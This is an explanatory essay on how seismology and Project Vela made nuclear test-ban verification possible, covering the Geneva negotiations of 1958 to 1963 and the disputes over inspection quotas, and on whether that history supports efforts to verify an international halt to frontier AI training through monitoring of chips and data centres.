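# Seismic verification of nuclear test bans as a precedent for verifying a halt to frontier AI

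## The claim that seismology made test bans possible, and why it is applied to AI

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states not to explode nuclear weapons, or not to explode them in certain places or above a certain size. A ban on underground tests is the hardest to verify because a deep enough explosion releases no radioactive debris at the surface, and the only trace that travels far is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. So from the late 1950s, whether anyone could verify a complete ban became largely a question for seismologists. Some people who want governments to be able to limit or halt the training of advanced AI systems treat this history as a precedent and as a reason to fund the equivalent science today.

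In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons (kt), the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. Most states have ratified it, but it is not in force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, CNN, 2026).

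### Who makes the comparison

Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made this claim in June 2026 on a Center for Humane Technology podcast, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. When the host asked for a story from history, Fist cited seismic monitoring as a case where "a technology enabled an agreement to happen". He argued that stations around the world can detect underground explosions, and that without them nobody could have told whether a state was complying, so there would have been no ban on underground tests to sign. He called the outcome "a very big success story", saying that no signatory had tested since, which the US government disputes.

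Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told the same history, focusing on the doubters. A physicist at RAND, a research institute close to the US military, and others had said that nobody could definitively distinguish the signals of an explosion from those of an earthquake. Egan said this slowed the push for a ban for quite a while. The monitoring system was built anyway and has since detected all six North Korean tests. She concludes that people can mistake a hard technical problem for an impossible one, and that this mistake has harmful political consequences.

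The engineering firm Amodo writes "We've done this before" in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post that followed the open letter of July 2026 in which AI company employees asked for tools to "pace" the frontier. The firm names two models: Project Vela, an American programme begun in 1959 to research ways of detecting nuclear explosions, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo builds AI verification hardware, so it stands to gain if governments accept the argument. Its head, Tom Milton, admits to "talking our own book" in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

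In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund working prototypes of AI verification. They cite Vela, which the agency ran under its earlier name, ARPA, and describe it as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. That describes only part of the programme. According to DARPA's *Vela*, it developed sensors for explosions in space, in the upper atmosphere and under water in support of that treaty, but it also produced a worldwide seismograph network for underground tests, which the treaty allowed. The seismic work, which is the most relevant part for AI, served a ban that nobody had yet agreed to. If anything, this makes it a closer match for AI, where no agreement exists either.

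Seismologists make a similar claim about their own field. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification*, a session description for the Seismological Society of America, credits defence agencies led by DARPA with providing the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations since Vela began.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common and have many critics. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), covers test bans as one of three groups of treaties. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that private companies develop it, that people disagree about its risks, and that it is digital and hard to detect. The test-ban comparison avoids some of these objections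 because it concerns measurement and does not depend on AI resembling a bomb, but the objection about detection applies directly. Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, take roughly this position in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). They find the general analogy troubled but think verification is one of the areas where it gives useful guidance.

### Three links

The argument is a chain:

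- Public money produced the measuring science.
- The science made a ban verifiable.
- Verifiability made a ban politically possible.

Any of these could be false while the other two hold, so it is worth testing them one at a time.

The record mostly supports the claim that government funding advanced the science. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the seismology of the 1950s as a small field, with a few tens of institutions working from paper records that outsiders rarely saw. Around 1960 both superpowers began new efforts in instruments and research, which turned seismology into a modern quantitative science in little more than a decade. The hope of a treaty was one motive, but each government also wanted to learn about the other's underground weapon tests and would presumably have paid for some of the work anyway. The field also relied on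 data from the testing that a ban would have stopped. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, and these showed how well seismic monitoring worked.

The same paper strongly supports the claim that seismology made test bans verifiable. It finds that by the late 1960s seismic methods had reached the capability the United States had asked for in 1963, even though nobody built the global network that experts recommended in 1958.

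That finding is a problem for the last step. If the methods were good enough by the late 1960s and the comprehensive treaty came only in 1996, verifiability alone did not bring about a ban. Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political throughout, both within and between states, and expects the same for AI. *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 War on the Rocks article on AI verification, attributes even the failure of 1963 to politics. The Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Governments, not seismologists, chose these figures, based on how much doubt they could accept. The article adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

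How much this hurts the argument depends on how strong a claim one makes. Amodo writes that verification technologies "enabled extraordinary international coordination", which is easily read as a claim that the tools brought about the treaties. The Institute for Progress report makes the more cautious claim that the ability to verify is "often necessary" before parties will sign. That claim is enough to justify research now if the research takes longer than a political opening lasts, because governments that start only when the opening comes will miss it. The same claim does not support a prediction that funding the research will bring a halt closer.

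Verification may also affect what kind of agreement states reach more than whether they reach one. The 1963 treaty covered the places where governments believed they could catch a violation and left out underground tests, where they doubted it. Richards and Zavales give that doubt as part of the reason. Fist and his co-authors make a similar argument about AI. They say that with today's tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would probably have to resort to mass inspections or shutting down data centres, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. The think tank that cites Vela therefore wants the research partly to avoid a general halt, while advocates of a halt want much of the same research to help bring one about.

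### What verification has to do

Monitoring means collecting evidence, and verification means judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement. For an underground explosion, the work has four parts.

1. Detect. An instrument has to pick a signal out of the background noise of the ground.
2. Locate. The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, passes through the Earth's interior and reaches different stations at different times, and from those times analysts can work out where it began. First they have to decide which signals at which stations belong to the same event. This is harder than it sounds. Richards and Zavales put the number of earthquakes with waves comparable to those of Rainier, a 1.7 kt American underground test of 1957, at about ten a day.
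3. Identify. Analysts need a discriminant, a measurable feature that separates explosions from earthquakes. The one that negotiators relied on in 1958 was the direction of the first movement. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should move up first, while an earthquake should make it move down first at some of them.
4. Resolve the doubtful cases. Some events will fit either explanation. The usual remedy is an on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the place.

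Analysts can mistake an earthquake for an explosion or an explosion for an earthquake. Ten earthquakes a day is about 3,650 a year. If a discriminant wrongly flagged 1 percent of them as explosions, a rate invented for illustration, it would raise about 36 false alarms a year. If one state also carried out a single secret test and the discriminant caught it, each flagged event would have less than a 3 percent chance of being the test. Location helps a great deal, since many earthquakes happen where nobody could plausibly have dug a test shaft, but it does not eliminate the problem. Analysts can set a stricter standard for raising the alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more real tests, or a looser one, which does the reverse. Reducing both errors together requires better instruments, more data or a better discriminant, which research funding can provide.

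Both errors are harmful. A state that misses a violation keeps its own promise while its rival gets ahead. Western governments feared this would happen if the Soviet Union tested in secret, because its society was so closed. A false alarm leads to an accusation against a state that has done nothing wrong, and perhaps to a demand to inspect its territory, which the Soviet Union regarded as a cover for espionage. Enough false alarms would also lead everyone to ignore the true ones. Richards and Zavales call the question of how much of either error to tolerate ultimately political, and they describe how officials in 1958 kept handing it to technical experts.

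A dispute from February 2026 shows how doubt about a suspected test can persist. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. Rob Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the 1996 treaty's monitoring system, replied that the system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. China's embassy in Washington said that China keeps to its testing moratorium.

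DiNanno and Floyd could both be right, because any Chinese test may have been too small to detect. Hansler and Atwood quote Floyd as saying that the system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT and above, and DiNanno had spoken of Chinese preparations for yields in the hundreds of tons. Parties can use the treaty's procedures for settling such questions only once it is in force. DiNanno suggested that suspicion of Chinese testing lay behind President Trump's call in 2025 for American testing to resume. None of this shows that China tested, but Fist's statement that no signatory has done so is less certain than he made it sound.

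### Compute, training and a halt

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question or write a program. Both require computation, or "compute", which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the most powerful systems of that year had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Treaty drafters like training compute as a measure because they can set a numerical limit on it, much as the limit for nuclear tests was set at 150 kilotons in 1974, though it doesn't measure what a model can do.

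Work on that scale needs many thousands of AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel, wired together in a data centre. Most verification proposals therefore concentrate on hardware. Egan told the Center for Humane Technology that anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, whereas chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. In the same conversation, Fist estimated that the world holds around 20 million AI chips, that Nvidia designs about 90 percent of them, and that TSMC manufactures 90 percent of those. He also stressed that verification would target a relatively small number of very large sites, not anybody's laptop.

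Here, an AI halt means an international agreement to stop training AI systems beyond a set limit, for years or indefinitely. It would forbid the next, larger training run but could still allow continued use of existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require AI chips to be gathered in declared facilities, where monitors could check what the chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off.

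The four tasks carry over fairly directly. Monitors would have to detect and locate large concentrations of chips, including any that a state had not declared. Egan thinks this is feasible for now, because big data centres are easy to see from space and their owners have had little reason to hide them. Monitors would then have to identify what the chips were doing, and someone would have to inspect suspicious sites. The two cases differ most in identification. Most of the innocent events that confused seismologists were natural, so nobody controlled how they looked. With AI, the innocent and forbidden workloads can run on the same chips in the same building, under an operator who chooses how each looks from outside.

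## The Geneva negotiations of 1958 to 1963, which ended in a partial ban

People first demanded a test ban because of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the men aboard, and many doctors and biologists warned that tests in the atmosphere were spreading radioactive material around the world. By the mid-1950s both superpowers saw a need to discuss a ban, but the Soviet Union wanted everyone to stop testing first and set up controls afterwards, while the United States wanted the controls before it signed anything.

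In April 1958 President Eisenhower tried to get past this by proposing that experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban. He called such studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he agreed in May. According to Richards and Zavales, the two governments understood Eisenhower's phrase differently. The Soviet government thought the experts' meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, and sent a senior diplomat with its scientists. The US government expected the experts to find out whether a treaty was possible at all, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

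### Designing a network from one explosion

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The scientists agreed easily on how to detect tests in the air and in the oceans. Underground tests were much harder, because the scientists had only one to learn from. This was RAINIER, a 1.7 kt test that the United States fired in Nevada in September 1957. It was the first test anywhere to keep all its radioactive products underground.

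Even the evidence from RAINIER was poor. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, announced that no instrument more than about 400 km away had detected the explosion. After other scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had recorded many signals of about the same size within the same 24 hours, so an analyst who didn't know when the explosion took place could hardly have identified the one from RAINIER.

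A US government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, had already used RAINIER to conclude that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions as small as 1 or 2 kt. Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban, complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. That seems unfair, because the panel's report (circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*) had an appendix by Bethe and the weapons physicist Harold Brown on concealing underground tests.

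In Geneva the Soviet delegation first proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts. It based the spacing on how far the sound of an atmospheric test carries, and it expected the world's existing earthquake stations to cover underground tests. Western delegates replied that those stations could detect and identify only about 5 percent of events of 1 kt and above. They also objected to relying on stations run by a suspect state. Switching a few wires could reverse the recorded direction of the first ground movement, which was the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, and so make an explosion look like an earthquake.

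Brown and Richard Latter, a physicist at RAND, then estimated that meeting a stricter standard, identifying 90 percent of events of 1 kt and above, would require a network of about 650 stations. They assumed that analysts would need a clear first movement at five separate stations for each event. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, indicated that his government would not accept the network.

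William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed the design that both sides eventually agreed to recommend. It had 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships to listen for tests in the air and at sea. It needed about a quarter as many stations as the Americans had estimated, mainly because it was meant to identify 90 percent of events at 5 kt rather than at 1 kt, where it would identify only a small share. Each year, inspectors would also have to look into the events of 5 kt or more that it left unexplained, about 20 by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one.

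Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference written for American intelligence officers, describes Soviet concessions on several sensitive points. The Soviet side accepted 15 to 20 control posts on its soil with 30 or more staff at each, occasional sampling flights over its territory with foreign observers aboard, and the principle of inspection. It had also pressed for a network that worked down to 1 kt, which a government planning secret tests would have been unlikely to want. Scoville concluded that the Soviet government did not then intend to cheat. However, the experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect. Western delegates wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

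### New data, and an estimate that was badly wrong

The three nuclear powers began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958 and stopped testing soon afterwards. That month the United States had completed HARDTACK II, a series of tests in Nevada that included several underground explosions. These explosions produced weaker seismic waves than RAINIER had led seismologists to expect. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, from the end of December, records that the largest waves were about 60 percent of the expected size and that the first movement was harder to read at long distances. American seismologists concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5 kt explosions applied instead to explosions of about 20 kt.

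The weaker waves meant more false alarms, because a 5 kt explosion would now resemble smaller earthquakes, which are far more common than large ones. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the number of earthquakes resembling such an explosion might be ten to fifteen times the earlier estimate. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5 kt explosions. Of these, 100 to 500 would be in the Soviet Union and China, more than any treaty could have allowed inspectors to investigate.

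By the early 1970s seismologists had put the figure for the Soviet Union and China at approximately zero. Richards and Zavales trace Romney's figure to three estimates that later work changed:

- **How many earthquakes occur.** Romney put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year worldwide. The later figure is about 7,500.
- **How sensitive the network would be.** He thought a network like Penney's would work reliably only down to a magnitude of about 4 to 4.5. Later experience suggested 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations. The scale is logarithmic, so one whole unit means waves a tenth of the size.
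- **How large a signal an explosion makes.** He apparently used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. This makes magnitude 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kt. The relation that seismologists later found for Nevada, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, makes it about 10 kt. For the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan they found m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, which makes it only 2.5 kt.

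All three errors made a ban look harder to verify than it was. The third was especially misleading because the HARDTACK II data came from Nevada, while the treaty depended on what the Americans could detect in the Soviet Union. The rock around an explosion affects how much of its energy becomes seismic waves, and the rock along their path affects how quickly they fade. Romney's formula gives a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of about 4.4, while the later Kazakhstan formula gives about 5.0, and far fewer earthquakes are that large.

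There were early signs of this. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported that the waves were as strong as those from a 5 kt nuclear explosion under RAINIER's conditions. Albert Latter of RAND did not accept the claim, because the Soviet side had provided no details to confirm it. By modern estimates, the claim was about right. In December 1961 a 3 kt American explosion in New Mexico, GNOME, produced larger waves than a 5 kt explosion in Nevada had.

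Even with all three estimates corrected, some earthquakes would still have been hard to tell from explosions by the direction of the first ground movement alone, because background noise often hides it. The number of these unidentified earthquakes fell to about zero only with a better method, which compares waves passing through the Earth with waves along its surface. Seismologists were just beginning to develop this method when the negotiations ended.

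The estimate from August 1958, based on one explosion, was closer to the truth than the 1959 revision, which drew on more and better measurements. Nearly all the new measurements came from one kind of rock in one place. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, warned at the December meeting that further tests might change the calculations in either direction. His warning got less attention in the public debate than Romney's numbers. Anyone who measures AI training from outside a data centre will have a similar reason to ask how far the results apply to a rival's machines.

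### The same data, read along national lines

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the HARDTACK II data, saying that the Americans had used different seismographs from those specified at Geneva. Scientists from both sides discussed the data in November and December 1959. Kai-Henrik Barth read the verbatim records of those meetings for *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) and found that the scientists divided by nationality on nearly every unresolved question.

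The Soviet and American scientists disagreed about which stations to count. The Earth's structure weakens seismic waves at intermediate distances, and the Soviet scientists excluded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, while the Americans kept them. For BLANCA, the largest underground test of the series, the Soviet method gave an average magnitude of 5.1 and the American one 4.8. The two sides also disagreed about how magnitude rises with yield. Romney proposed M = 3.65 + log Y, which gives a magnitude close to that of the formula above at 5 kt but differs from it at smaller yields. The Soviet scientists proposed M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y.

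These seemingly small differences changed the scale of the problem. The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The American scientists now estimated 25,000, and the Soviet scientists settled on 3,000.

For a 1 kt explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Neither matches the relations that seismologists later found, which give 3.92 for Nevada, almost exactly halfway between the two, and 4.45 for Kazakhstan, higher than even the Soviet figure. The comparison is rough because the two sides also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use, but it suggests that each had chosen a defensible reading of limited data that also suited its government.

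Dishonesty is too simple an explanation for the two sides' disagreement. The American delegation included Bethe, who wanted a ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one. Together they presented the theory that decoupling could weaken an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Bethe thought the Soviet scientists seemed stunned. Barth found nothing in the records to show that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The meetings ended without a joint conclusion, and the question went back to the diplomats.

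### Twenty inspections, then seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed limiting the ban on underground tests to those above magnitude 4.75, with a fixed annual quota of inspections to check suspicious events. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold the following month, provided that all parties also temporarily stopped smaller tests, but it would not accept the quota. From then on the negotiators argued mostly about how many visits a year foreign inspectors could make to Soviet territory.

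| Date | What the United States wanted | What the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| From November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November–December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The American figure of 20 inspections was partly technical, since it equalled about 30 percent of the unidentified events that officials expected above magnitude 4.75. The 30 percent itself was a judgement about how much risk of exposure would deter a cheat, and was not derived from seismology. The estimated number of events also kept changing. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, report that American scientists had expected 60 to 100 such events a year in the Soviet Union. By 1962 new research had reduced this to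 between 10 and 15. At 30 percent, the new estimate would have required only three to five inspections, close to what Moscow had offered in 1961.

The United States applied the 30 percent rule differently. In March 1962 it had dropped the magnitude 4.75 threshold so that the ban would cover underground tests of every size, which also made smaller events eligible for inspection. It then expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, and 30 percent of those would be 15 to 23. The rule could therefore justify either side's number, depending on what the treaty covered. Seven inspections would reach 9 to 14 percent of the expected events, and three would reach 4 to 6 percent. Seismologists could estimate these percentages, but could not determine from seismic data which was enough.

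An inspection might also find nothing. Scoville explains that a deep test would leave its debris in a small volume of rock far below the surface. Inspectors would have to look for recent shafts, excavations or instruments, and might then have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The main purpose of inspections was to leave a violator unsure of escaping detection.

The Soviet numbers had even less basis in seismology. From late 1961 the Soviet government maintained that a state's own instruments outside the Soviet Union were enough, so no inspections were needed. When Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962, he told President Kennedy that he was doing so because the US Senate would not approve a treaty without some. He also believed the offer would settle the matter. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had each talked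 privately with Soviet officials that autumn, and Khrushchev understood from the reports that Washington would accept about three. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Wiesner had spoken of a "small number" to get talks moving again. Khrushchev later said that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to make the offer, felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more, and thought he could not ask the council for another concession.

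Soviet leaders saw inspectors as spies with a legal right of entry. They had been wary of this since the Conference of Experts, when Scoville wrote, in *Extract of a Letter from Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry*, that Soviet delegates were "very sensitive" about collecting air samples by aircraft even when no flight would cross their territory. To guard against spying, Khrushchev's 1962 offer required inspectors to travel in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows, and to carry no cameras. Kennedy promised not to use inspections to collect other intelligence, and American negotiators were willing to place sensitive defence sites off limits.

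The fear was reasonable whether or not Kennedy meant what he said. The War on the Rocks article on AI verification cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows a state is complying can also show an enemy where to attack it. Under the Western draft of 1962, the United States or Britain would have picked which Soviet events to inspect. The draft also left the size of the inspection area blank, because Western governments were asking for fewer visits and wanted each one to cover more than the 200 to 500 square kilometres they had previously proposed.

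The two sides ended four inspections apart, which makes them look closer than they were. In talks in January 1963, the Western negotiators wanted to settle how inspectors would choose a site, what methods they could use and who would go. The Soviet side refused to discuss any of this until the West accepted its number of inspections. Jacobson and Stein think the disagreement may have been considerably broader than the number of inspections, and report that many American officials doubted by then that bargaining over numbers would help.

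### The treaty of 1963

A ban that left out underground tests had been under discussion for years. American officials listed a ban on atmospheric tests alone as an option in December 1958, and Eisenhower proposed one in April 1959. Khrushchev rejected it because testing would continue underground and in space. In August 1962 the United States and Britain put forward drafts of a comprehensive treaty with inspections and a partial treaty without any control system, but the Soviet Union rejected both.

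On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time he did not demand that underground tests stop as well. Negotiations began in Moscow on 15 July with a last American attempt at a full ban. The American delegation included the seismologist Frank Press, but his hosts told him the Soviet seismologists were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within ten days the negotiators had agreed a text almost identical to the Western draft of the previous year, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

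The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and does not mention verification. Its drafters assumed that each state would use national technical means to monitor compliance. The treaty permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing state's borders.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set four conditions for supporting ratification: an extensive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly and better means of detecting violations. Kennedy agreed, and Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that this support came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. Fallout decreased greatly, but weapons development continued through underground testing.

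### Whether better seismology would have produced a full ban

There is a good case that inadequate science prevented a full ban. The uncertainty was real, and supporters of a treaty shared it. American seismologists placed the GNOME explosion so far from its true position that the site fell outside the area inspectors could have searched under Soviet proposals. They also estimated its depth at about 130 km when it was about 350 metres, which would have classified it as an earthquake. The officials who met in December 1958 treated the HARDTACK II results as an awkward fact they had to disclose, and James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, set up a panel to look for ways to repair the Geneva system.

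Better science did not bring the two sides closer to a full ban in 1962, so science was not the only obstacle. New research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than previously thought, and that instruments could detect explosions from farther away. The United States therefore asked for fewer inspections and accepted that Soviet staff could run the stations on Soviet soil under international supervision. Moscow replied that nothing had changed, because some inspections would still be obligatory. Most analysts whom Jacobson and Stein cite credit the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with changing the Soviet position. The two governments had come close to nuclear war and wanted an agreement of some kind.

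Politics also affected how American officials used their technical doubts. At the December 1958 meeting Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, agreed that the United States would look far better if talks broke down over controls than over its demand to link a test ban to wider disarmament. His agreement shows that officials knew the problem with controls was politically useful, though it doesn't mean that he invented the problem.

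Opponents of a ban could also keep raising the standard. In 1962 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, estimated that the proposed system might miss underground tests of up to 2 or 3 kt, and said a state could study most of the important scientific principles of weapons below that level. The system was no less capable than the one the experts had accepted in 1958. Every network misses explosions below some yield, so opponents can always make this kind of argument. Writing in 2013 about the later comprehensive treaty, Pierce Corden observes that as monitoring improved, assessments of effective verification moved towards ever smaller signals.

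Barth thinks that science and politics were inseparable here, since the data allowed more than one reading and each delegation chose the one that suited its government. That is a fair account of the 1959 meetings, but the argument for 20 inspections would have been very weak if Romney had told Congress that year that the number of confusing earthquakes was close to zero. Kennedy, who wanted a full ban, might then have been able to accept three. He would still have needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive treaty had enough support there even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. Some of that opposition rested on the pessimistic estimates, so better ones might have won over some senators. They would not have changed the first condition of the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep testing underground for reasons unrelated to detection.

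## Project Vela and the worldwide seismograph network

Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. In March 1959 the panel that James Killian had set up to repair the Geneva system, chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, recommended spending about $18 million a year on research and better instruments. The Berkner Panel also wanted another $12 million in each of two years for underground chemical and nuclear explosions, to supply data for monitoring research.

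Within six months, on 2 September 1959, the Defense Department began the ARPA research programme that became Project Vela, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Defense Media Network lists its three parts as Vela Hotel, for instruments in space; Vela Sierra, for instruments on the ground; and Vela Uniform, for seismology.

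Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, an abstract for a meeting of petroleum geologists, puts the project at $10 million in its first fiscal year, which ended in June 1960, and at a rate of about $66 million in the next. These figures are hard to reconcile with the panel's, since the second is more than double the $30 million the panel had outlined for a year with test explosions. Eisenhower had announced a major expansion in May 1960, and Bates calls the result the largest earth science project then under way in the country.

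Bates's figure covers the whole of Vela Uniform, which comprised basic research, new instruments, prototype detection stations and a programme of underground explosions. The National Research Council counts only seismology, including the cost of building and running stations, and gives a total of $202 million before 1970, not adjusted for inflation. That is about $20 million a year, close to the panel's $18 million. At Bates's rate, the programme would have spent $202 million in little more than three years. The explosions probably account for some of the difference. ARPA may also have left part of the money unspent, because it had to postpone the first nuclear shots. By the Council's count, American spending on seismology averaged nearly thirty times its earlier level for a decade.

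### Stations, arrays and test explosions

The panel's most urgent request was for modern instruments at 100 to 200 of the world's existing earthquake stations. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey carried this out by building the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which soon had about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Each station recorded continuously on photographic paper in the same format.

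Standard equipment mattered because magnitude depends on the size of the recorded waves, and seismologists can compare sizes only if they know how much each instrument magnifies the ground's movement. In 1959, fewer than thirty of the stations that had recorded the two largest HARDTACK II explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Soviet and American delegations had been arguing over averages from this small group.

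The network was already producing results in 1961, although DARPA dates it to the later 1960s and the 1970s. Six of its stations, and one in Sweden, recorded the first Soviet underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961. Several more recorded a French test in Algeria in May 1962. None of these stations was on the testing state's territory, so the recordings showed that a government could observe at least the larger underground tests from far away.

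The panel also wanted larger arrays. An array is a group of seismometers whose records analysts add together, so that the signal builds up while much of the random noise cancels out. The Geneva experts had planned on about ten seismometers at each control post, and the panel recommended 100. If the noise at each instrument is independent, ten times as many instruments improve the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of ten, or about three. This would have helped because American seismologists had concluded from HARDTACK II that they could read the first movement of the ground reliably only if it was at least three times as large as the noise, rather than twice as large, as they had thought.

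ARPA's programme built seven small arrays in the United States to the Geneva design. The first, at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, seemed able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 3,000 km away. American seismologists at the time equated that magnitude with an explosion of about 1 kt, but they did not expect to identify explosions reliably below about 5 kt. Other researchers improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten by lowering seismometers into deep boreholes, away from wind and traffic at the surface.

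Some of the most useful work was a new estimate of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes, which required no new hardware. The Americans had extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936 to get 100 a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4. With newer data they reduced these figures to about 40 and 170. This was one reason the United States could ask for fewer inspections in 1962.

The research also turned up new difficulties. An explosion in loose, dry sediment produced waves only a seventh as large as those from an explosion in tuff, the soft volcanic rock in which the Americans had tested in Nevada. It would probably leave a visible hollow at the surface, however. Seismologists had misjudged GNOME's location because seismic waves travel through the Earth's crust at different speeds in different regions. They could correct for this in a region once they had recorded an event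 there whose true position they knew. For most of the Soviet Union, Western seismologists had no such event and no way to arrange one.

Test explosions served this purpose elsewhere, but nuclear ones were politically awkward. The Soviet government objected that the United States could use them to develop weapons under cover of research. It had some reason to worry, since the Defense Department planned to add weapons-effects experiments to some of the shots. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, and ARPA went ahead with chemical explosions only. In 1961 American negotiators offered to seek a law that would let Soviet experts inspect the inside of the devices, but the talks collapsed the following January. Nuclear shots for Vela Uniform took place later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* lists tests in Nevada, in Mississippi and on Amchitka Island in Alaska.

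The standard network recorded earthquakes all over the world. Its biggest scientific return was important evidence supporting plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. University scientists therefore had reasons beyond test bans to take part. According to the opening chapter of the 1997 National Academies report, universities produced almost all the key ideas in seismic monitoring, and the Defense Department funded much of that work.

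### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The Geneva experts had relied on the direction of the first ground movement, but even with perfect instruments this test could only rule explosions out. A single clear downward movement shows that an event was an earthquake, but finding upward movement in every clear reading does not prove that it was an explosion, because the ground may have moved down where noise hid the movement or where there was no station. At the expert talks of late 1959, Western delegates said they knew of no feature that positively identified an event as an explosion.

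The method also failed in practice. P-waves often emerge from the background noise as a slowly growing oscillation, so the first swing is the smallest and the most easily hidden by noise. An analyst who misses it may mistake the second swing for the first and get the direction wrong. The problem is worst for small events, which are also the most numerous.

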